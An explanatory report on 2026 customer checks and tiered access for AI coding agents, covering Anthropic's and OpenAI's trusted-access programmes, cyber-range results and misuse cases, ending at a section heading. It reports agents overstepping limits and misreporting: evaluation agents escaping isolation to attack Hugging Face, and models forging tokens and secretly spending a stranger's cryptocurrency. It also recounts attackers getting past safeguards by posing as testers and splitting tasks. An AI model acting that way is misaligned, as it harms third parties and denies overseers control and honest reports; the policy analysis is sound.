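# Customer verification and tiered access for advanced AI coding agents

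## What are customer checks and access tiers for coding agents?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI model with tools that plans, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little human input. Customer checks and access tiers are the rules companies use to decide who may use their agents and for what. Most of these rules concern computer security, because an agent that can find and repair flaws in a program can usually also exploit them. Since early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have reserved some of their agents' strongest security abilities for customers who prove who they are and, at the higher tiers, what kind of work they do.

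### Why many steps matter

Earlier coding tools suggested how to finish a line that a programmer had started. The programmer decided whether to keep the suggestion, ran the program and worked out what to do next. An agent works toward a goal. Asked to make a failing test pass, it reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the test, reads the error message and tries again, often dozens of times. Its harness makes this possible. This is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) described a change from models that finish a few lines in an editor to models that work alone for hours or even days.

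An unskilled customer can get more help with a cyberattack from a coding agent than from a completion tool. Breaking into a company's network takes many small steps. The intruder has to find the machines, get into one of them, steal a password there, try it on the next machine, and so on, and a failure at any step can end the attempt. A completion tool can help with any single step, such as writing a script that scans the network, but a person still has to know which step comes next and what to do when one fails. An agent can also handle these decisions, which are the slow part of the work and take training to learn.

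The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, builds its exercises around the same distinction. In some, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that even the hardest of these test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks.

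The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tracks the length of security tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In February 2026, AISI estimated that the task length the best models could handle at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more, every time. AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a low limit that understates what the models can do. The institute concedes that six tasks are a thin basis for a trend line, but the jump from minutes to a working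 day is too large to be explained by the choice of tasks.

### One request, two kinds of customer

Suppose a ticket seller's website uses an open-source library to read the pictures that visitors upload. A scanner flags forty places in the library's code where an oversized picture might overwrite the computer's memory. Many of these will be false alarms, so somebody asks a coding agent to check whether one of the reported flaws can be exploited. The agent installs a copy of the library, feeds it a malformed picture, watches what happens and adjusts the picture. It ends up either with a file that lets the sender run commands on the machine, or with the finding that an earlier check in the code makes the flaw unreachable.

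A defender asks for this to know what to fix first. Anthropic promotes the service on those grounds in its product page *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, where it says that confirming exploitability lets engineers spend their time on real problems. An attacker asks for it to use the malformed picture to break in. Both can type the same words, supply the same code and want the same answer. The library is public, so having a copy proves nothing about the person who has it, and an attacker can easily claim to own the website. OpenAI makes the same point with an even simpler request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a responsible repair or a break-in.

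Such abilities are usually called dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. A company doesn't need to check a customer's identity to refuse a request to encrypt a hospital's files for ransom, or to let an agent install a published security update. Requests are harder to judge when they involve testing exploits, analysing malicious software or probing a network for weak points. An agent can pick up some context as it works, such as whether its target is a test copy or a live website, but a careful attacker can do most of the preparation on a test copy.

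If a request does not show whether it is for defense or attack, a company can refuse all such requests and turn away defenders, or allow them all and help attackers too. Anthropic leans towards refusal for the general public. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's generally available models block most security work but allow routine jobs such as reviewing code and patching known flaws. The remaining option is to check the customer as well as the request. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) supports this option, arguing that risk depends on the user, the evidence that the user can be trusted and the level of access, as well as on the model.

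### The gates

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a provider finds out who a customer is and what they want a service for, before or while serving them. The practice comes from banking, where anti-money-laundering laws require banks to identify anyone opening an account and to watch for payments that do not fit what they know of that person. In the United States, the Patriot Act of 2001 required banks to have formal customer identification programmes, and many other countries have similar rules.

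Identity verification is the part of a KYC check that confirms a person or organisation is who they say they are. For its security programme, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may ask for a live selfie taken with a phone. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. These checks don't show what a customer plans to do, but they let the company identify whom to ban or report if something goes wrong.

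A usage tier limits how much a customer may use, and the limit usually rises with payment history or account age. Anthropic's subscriptions have a similar system. Customers on the Pro plan can use the Mythos models only by buying extra credits, while those on the more expensive Max and Ultra plans can use up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and the related Fable. Limits like these slow down somebody who wants to search thousands of programs for flaws, but they do little to hinder somebody who needs only one break-in. A full-length attempt at a simulated network attack costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

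An access tier is a level of permission that determines which models or abilities a customer may use. Companies mostly grant these permissions through trusted-access programmes, which loosen a model's safeguards for vetted customers. Safeguards are the trained refusals, automatic filters and monitoring that block or detect harmful use. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords, and uses automatic classifiers to look for signs of suspicious activity.

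A company can loosen restrictions for an approved customer by giving them the same model as everyone else with fewer refusals and blocks, or by offering a separate model that it has trained to be more permissive. OpenAI does both. Some safeguards remain in either case. Anthropic, for example, forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data at every tier. Companies usually check the applicant's line of work as well as their identity, and for the higher tiers they want evidence of that work.

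These checks and tiers work only if the company controls access to the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, so the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut a customer off. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Once it is released, the developer loses those controls, and users can often remove the model's trained refusals.

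### "The Last Ones" and the jump of April 2026

Security trainers use "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which people can practise attacks without harming anyone. AISI built one for AI models, called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network of about 20 machines across four subnetworks. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The model must survey the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. It can use Kali Linux, a standard collection of tools for security testers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

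The range is undefended, which makes it easier in one important respect than a well-run real network. No staff watch for intruders, the usual defensive software is missing, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the test. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier, averaged 16. In a second round of tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that Anthropic gave the stronger version of Mythos Preview to its first outside users, so their model was probably more capable than the original 3-in-10 result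 suggests.

AISI concluded from the first result only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody had given it network access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Being able to attack weakly defended systems is still a lot of capability to offer to anyone with a credit card, because many small organisations have such systems.

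Much of the present gating followed from this jump. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that a wide release would be too dangerous. In April, Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, and a week later OpenAI added new tiers to its own programme. OpenAI had started that programme in February with a weaker model, so the jump does not explain all of the gating. But verification then mainly spared security workers some needless refusals on a model that other customers could also use, rather than controlling access to the whole model.

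"The Last Ones" is no longer much of a test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. It also notes that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

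AISI ran these tests with the models' security safeguards switched off, so the results roughly measure the capabilities that access controls restrict. An ordinary customer should get much less capability. Anyone with a suitable OpenAI account can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but only organisations in the company's top security tier can have it refuse fewer requests.

### Timeline, February to December 2026

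- 5 February: OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, with identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only route to more permissive models.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, which gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. They numbered roughly 50 at the start, and on 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the project to about 150 more organisations.
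- 14 April: OpenAI adds further tiers to its programme and reserves a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest of them.
- June: a US export-control directive suspends foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone in order to comply. The government lifts the directive on 30 June, by the account of Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*.
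- 10 August: OpenAI expands Daybreak, its suite of security products, a date that comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). The expansion brings in two tiers, Blue and Red, and another restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported.
- 6 October: Anthropic replaces the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, and includes its Mythos models in each.
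- December: OpenAI offers standard access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, plus a separate approval for the model that OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced on 5 November. Anthropic's three tiers are Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, and stricter login rules for the first of them take effect on 15 December.

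## Which kinds of misuse could a customer check prevent?

A customer check can stop an attacker in two ways. Identity verification deters people who don't want the company to know who they are, and makes it harder for banned users to return under another name. A use-case review, in which the company asks applicants to describe their work and provide evidence of it, can turn away people with no legitimate need for the restricted abilities. Under the present programmes, both matter only for requests that the model's safeguards would otherwise block, because an attacker who gets enough help from the ordinary version of a model has no reason to apply.

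Whether a customer check works also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. After studying 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that technical skill is no longer a fair guide to how dangerous a hacker is, and that high-risk users now stand out by how they orchestrate AI agents. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of the study, 67.3% of the accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Money, infrastructure and time probably help an attacker get past a customer check more than skill does, because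 the attacker can use them to obtain a convincing false identity.

Most of what the public knows about such misuse comes from the AI companies, which can report only what they detect and choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, contains the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. The attackers who got caught may also have been the careless ones, which would make attackers look easier to stop than they are. The companies also cover different kinds of misuse. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mostly concern scams and covert influence campaigns, and none describes a break-in by a coding agent. Most documented intrusions therefore involve Anthropic's Claude, but this is not evidence that criminals prefer it.

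### Opportunistic criminals

In mid-2025 one criminal used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) lists at least 17 possible victims within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points to find weak ones, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then analysed the stolen financial records to work out what each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

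The criminal had claimed, in a standing file of instructions for Claude Code, to be an authorised security tester working under support contracts with the companies concerned. A model can't check such a claim, but a reviewer can ask for the contract or ring the client. A use-case review would therefore probably have kept this person out of a trusted-access programme. An identity check alone might have been enough, since few extortionists would want to identify themselves to a company that shares information with the police. But Claude did the work in 2025 without any special access, so these checks would have helped only if the ordinary model had refused.

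Checks look most promising against this group, whose members have little money or time to spend on a false identity. Agents are making the group larger. Anthropic found people with few technical skills developing ransomware, which would previously have taken years of training. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that agents have made it impossible to say how many people can mount an attack. They cite JadePuffer, a ransomware operation from July 2026, as the first on record that an AI model carried out entirely.

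An attacker who works alone can still get around both checks. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions. The attacks ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes through which a customer's software uses a model. Neither check would have stopped them, because any check would have examined the owners of the keys. Tiered access could have limited the damage, because a key stolen from an ordinary customer gives access only to the ordinary model.

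### Organised crime

Criminal groups can put more resources into getting past a check. Anthropic's 2026 report describes several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. It also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. The affiliates stole AI keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. As with the hacktivist, an identity check on the account holder would have found a legitimate company.

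One of the attackers claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. This is a problem for use-case reviews because a reviewer might accept a record of paid bounties as evidence that an applicant is an independent security researcher, and this attacker's record would have been genuine.

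Some criminals attack the access controls themselves. A Russian-speaking group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, according to Anthropic. The group also lured people to imitation verification pages, let them complete a real identity check and took over the verified session. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Mythos models or on Fable. Vetting can't fully explain that, since Fable was open to the general public with strong safeguards against security work. The safeguards may have been the main reason in both cases.

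A company's checks also cover only its own models. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described what the group believes is the first zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. This one got past the second login step of a popular administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It doesn't believe the model was Gemini, and if that's right, checks on Google's customers could not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the attackers OpenAI banned increasingly seemed to use several companies' models, so a ban from one company may do little to stop them.

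Verifying a customer's name may not reveal a criminal connection. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose users were building password stealers and a program for controlling other people's computers. OpenAI linked the users to Russian-speaking criminal groups because they had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel devoted to those groups, which they would have been unlikely to disclose on an application form.

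### State groups

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. People chose the targets, and Claude Code did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which included looking for weaknesses, writing exploits, testing stolen passwords and sorting the stolen data. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one example in which the agent worked for one to four hours and a person then needed two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. The agent sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work.

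The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless alone. A use-case review could have tested the first trick by requiring the group to produce a registered firm and some clients. That takes effort and leaves a trail, although a state can set up a front company and issue real passports in false names. The second trick requires no application if the ordinary model will do each small task, because the attacker can stay an ordinary customer. Monitoring eventually caught the group because of its sustained activity, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

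A form would have been even less able to catch a later campaign, which Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. When a security product recognised their malware, AI agents rewrote and retested it until the product no longer recognised it. No reviewer would knowingly approve this kind of work, but the operators did it on generally available models, so the failure was in the safeguards.

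Another case shows how little a reviewer can learn from a CV. Anthropic traced an operation against roughly fifty organisations to Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, two of whom were computing undergraduates. One had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive security job at another. Their agents searched network equipment around the clock for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. On paper, the former intern resembles many honest young security researchers. A customer check might have excluded the students because of where they lived, but probably not because of their stated occupations.

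Usage limits may help somewhat against groups that rely on large numbers of prompts. Google observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. A low usage limit on each new account would force the group to open more accounts.

North Korea also presents the opposite problem, in which customers make ordinary requests. Its operatives use Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false pretences, and Anthropic says the pay is meant to fund weapons programmes. Of the activity that the company analysed in 2025, 61% was front-end web development and 26% was general programming. A use-case review would accurately find that these customers were doing web development, so only an identity check could expose the fraud. The operatives might pass that check too, because they already make a living by deceiving employers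 about who they are.

### Companies copying a model

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, is also misuse from the provider's point of view. Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies worldwide. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, under way by early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. The campaign used more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). OpenAI linked some of the accounts to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence.

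Developers who copy a model by distillation, training their own model on its outputs, mostly want its general skill at coding and reasoning. They don't need to join the security programmes, so a use-case review for security work would not catch them. Identity checks on every customer would at least make thousands of false accounts more expensive. Withholding a model from the public may do more to prevent copying. Anthropic has seen several Chinese developers try to distil its generally available models, but has seen no attempt on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

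### Legitimate customers who overstep

A security firm with permission to test one client's network might also use its access to the coding agent against a competitor, or an employee might use it for personal purposes. Vetting can't rule this out, because the applicant is what they claim to be and may have meant well when they applied. There is little evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic does not describe any of the hackers in its 2026 report as an approved security customer, and a firm's misuse would be hard to distinguish from its normal work.

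The nearest documented case comes from outside computer security. Anthropic traced about 70 fabricated news websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The agency used Claude to write and rewrite at least 8,913 political stories in about 20 languages, and its political line changed depending on who was paying. An identity check would have confirmed that the agency was a real business, and the agency could have given advertising copy as its purpose.

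Asking a person to approve an agent's actions doesn't prevent deliberate misuse either. Happe and colleagues count such approval as protection against accidents, since somebody who means harm can approve the attack. Identity checks are more useful after an attack. A registered firm has clients, contracts and an address for a lawsuit, and it could lose business if it lost access. These risks should deter firms more than they deter criminals, who have less to lose under their own names.

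### Agents that misbehave with no malicious user

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

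Some of the test tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one began to look for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory, the store from which they all installed software, and on 8 July one of them turned part of it into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there over the following days. They soon worked out how to generate the flags they were meant to capture, but they wrongly assumed that OpenAI's scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scoring worked, and about 700 agents took part. OpenAI says they escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

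The investigation is limited because the three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read over a thousand very long transcripts, and gave the company the right to remove non-public information. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

No customer check applies to this case. The user was the company that built the model, its purpose was a safety test, and nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. Monitoring the agents and isolating them better would have helped. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

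Agents have also taken unauthorised actions during ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reported that OpenAI models asked only to look up public data broke into the live systems, forged access tokens and took non-public records. Another model had no funds for a coding task, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and didn't mention this in its report. A verified customer with an honest purpose could trigger the same behaviour. Trusted access might make it worse if the looser safeguards let an agent go further before anything stops it.

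### Actors and gates

The ratings below are rough judgements based on these cases. They assume that the ordinary model refuses most offensive security work and that, for misuse that needs no special access, identity checks also cover ordinary customers.

| Actor | Identity verification | Use-case review | Usage limits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic criminals | Strong | Strong | Weak | Stolen keys |
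| Organised crime | Some | Some | Weak | Stolen keys, hijacked verification, genuine bounty records |
| State groups | Weak | Some | Some | Front companies, attacks split into harmless-looking tasks |
| Companies copying a model | Some | Weak | Some | Thousands of false accounts |
| Legitimate customers who overstep | Some, mostly as a deterrent | Some | Weak | Honest credentials at the time of applying |
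| Agents with no malicious user | None | None | None | The customer isn't the source of the harm |

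## How do the AI companies' trusted-access programmes work?

An AI company can pick which defenders get a restricted model, or it can take applications and vet the applicants. Anthropic picked its partners when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, and now takes applications for its newer Mythos models. OpenAI has taken applications since February 2026. Both companies change their rules often, and the rules below are from early December 2026.

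### Partners that the company chooses

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The organisations included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it wanted defenders to have time to find and repair flaws before attackers got a model of similar ability. A period like this, in which only selected defenders may use a model, is a defender-first window.

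Anthropic picked its partners by how much harm an attack on them could do. In June it added about 150 organisations, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners came from more than 15 countries. Some ran power, water or healthcare services, and many maintained software that other organisations depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access to the model.

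Choosing well-known institutions makes it much easier to tell defenders from attackers. A water company, for example, has an obvious reason to protect its own systems. But Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced security abilities, and it would struggle to pick that many by hand.

In August, Anthropic began to offer some of Mythos 5's abilities without giving customers direct access to the model. Customers on its Enterprise plan can use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but can't use the scanner to ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model. That seems right, although an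 attacker can still learn where to attack from a list of flaws, and a customer can scan somebody else's open-source library by copying it into their own account.

Google also starts with defenders it chooses. Its programme gives early access to organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the members as a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) reserved a specialised model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners, who use it through CodeMender, Google's agent for fixing software flaws.

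Google also gave Fairwind members first access to Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model it launched at the end of September, without the usual security safeguards (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). It planned to offer the model to developers, businesses and consumers later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Fairwind therefore resembles Glasswing more than it resembles Anthropic's present programme.

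Microsoft is a Glasswing partner and also sells other companies' models. Customers who use Claude through Microsoft's Foundry platform must apply to Anthropic if they want looser safeguards. Several of the main Chinese developers release models for anyone to download, so they could vet only the customers of their own hosted services.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens Claude's security safeguards for approved customers on paid plans. Until October it covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, but all three current tiers also include recent Mythos models. Customers in every tier can use the same models, and the tiers differ in the kinds of security work the safeguards allow. Anthropic says safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay in place for everyone.

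Defense Access covers investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, writing rules that detect attacks, and checking whether reported flaws are real. Security teams can apply, and so can individuals such as independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and bug bounty hunters. Applicants verify their identity or their organisation's, describe their work, and accept the programme's terms. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of users in an organisation.

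Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. It also allows penetration testing, which is a simulated attack on a client's or employer's systems, and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. An organisation needs Anthropic's Enterprise plan or API access, and at most 75 of its people may use this tier.

Specialized Access is for teams that have permission to attack the most important systems, such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. It also covers research into the most severe techniques, and it has a limit of 25 people. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test such systems and list the tasks they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators of critical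 infrastructure.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Its description of the process leaves open whether officials can veto an applicant. Anthropic said in October that members of Project Glasswing move into this tier and don't need new approval for current models.

It can be hard to tell whether a task falls under Defense Access or Red Team Access. The ticket seller in the earlier example wanted to know whether a malformed picture could let an attacker into its website. Defense Access allows this kind of work, which is validating a flaw. But the most convincing way to validate a flaw is to write a working exploit, which falls under Red Team Access. Anthropic warns that approved customers may still encounter refusals and blocks on work that their tier permits.

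Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent.

#### The evidence

For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for different evidence from different applicants:

- An in-house team proves that its employer has a security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (from an independent audit of how a company manages security) or a paid bug bounty programme at least a year old. It names the team's leader and rough size and confirms that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also shows its skill through testers' certificates, public research or a redacted test report.
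- A government team provides the same, except for the proof of a security programme.
- An established testing firm needs one proof in its own name. This can be a testing accreditation such as CREST, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Authority to assign CVE numbers also counts.
- A smaller firm with none of these needs to have been in business for at least a year, going by its registration. It must have public information about its testing services and at least two testers with offensive-security certificates. It also sends a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

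Anthropic prefers evidence that it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public register. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It also weighs factors that an applicant can't easily change. In October, it listed the organisation's legal environment, the risk that somebody diverts the AI's abilities to another use, and the risk that someone compels the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

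#### Keys, records and waiting times

Many of the attackers in Anthropic's threat reports used stolen API keys, a risk that the programme's login rules address. Defense Access customers may use API keys only if the keys expire within seven days, and from 15 December they may not use them at all. Anthropic recommends replacing them with Workload Identity Federation, in which a customer's system proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential. For the two higher tiers, an administrator already has to turn off API keys in Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for API customers. A stolen short-lived credential soon stops working, but an attacker who controls an approved user's computer could still work through that person's account.

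Organisations in the higher tiers also promise to use phishing-resistant logins, control their testers' devices, restrict outgoing network connections and run background checks. Specialized Access adds malware protection on managed devices and single sign-on, which puts an organisation's logins under one central system.

Anthropic normally requires approved customers to let it keep data on their use so that it can look for misuse. Under an earlier application form, the *Cyber Use Case*, it rejected organisations with zero data retention, meaning that the provider keeps no record of prompts and outputs. It now admits those that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, but only for internal work. It is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Until that system is available,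 customers on Amazon's Bedrock platform can join only with an exemption, because Bedrock doesn't yet let people review warnings from automatic filters.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing Red Team reviews. It has no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait for a higher one, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

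#### Work for clients

Approval at any tier covers security work on an organisation's own code, products and systems, as well as independent bug bounty research. A firm that works for clients needs a separate approval for each service it offers. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model. A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the programme.

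### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot OpenAI began in February. It has had its current tiers, Blue and Red, since August.

At launch, OpenAI's Blue tier removed the automatic filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained refusals in place. The Red tier gave customers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

The trained refusals matter far more for offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of requests for advanced attacks, such as combining several exploits or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Because the test focuses on advanced attacks, it is a poor guide to how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work.

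One example request was for a Mac program that avoids the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Of the models OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Thieves can use stolen cookies to get into other people's accounts, so it matters a great deal whom OpenAI admits to Red.

#### Which models refuse less

The tiers now cover a longer list of models, which OpenAI sets out as follows.

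| Model | No Daybreak access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for Blue users in organisations that have Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
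| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

A defender who has only Blue must therefore choose between an older model that refuses less and a newer one with the same restrictions as for any other customer. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users. Anthropic instead includes its strongest Mythos models in Defense Access but limits what customers may do with them.

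#### Getting in

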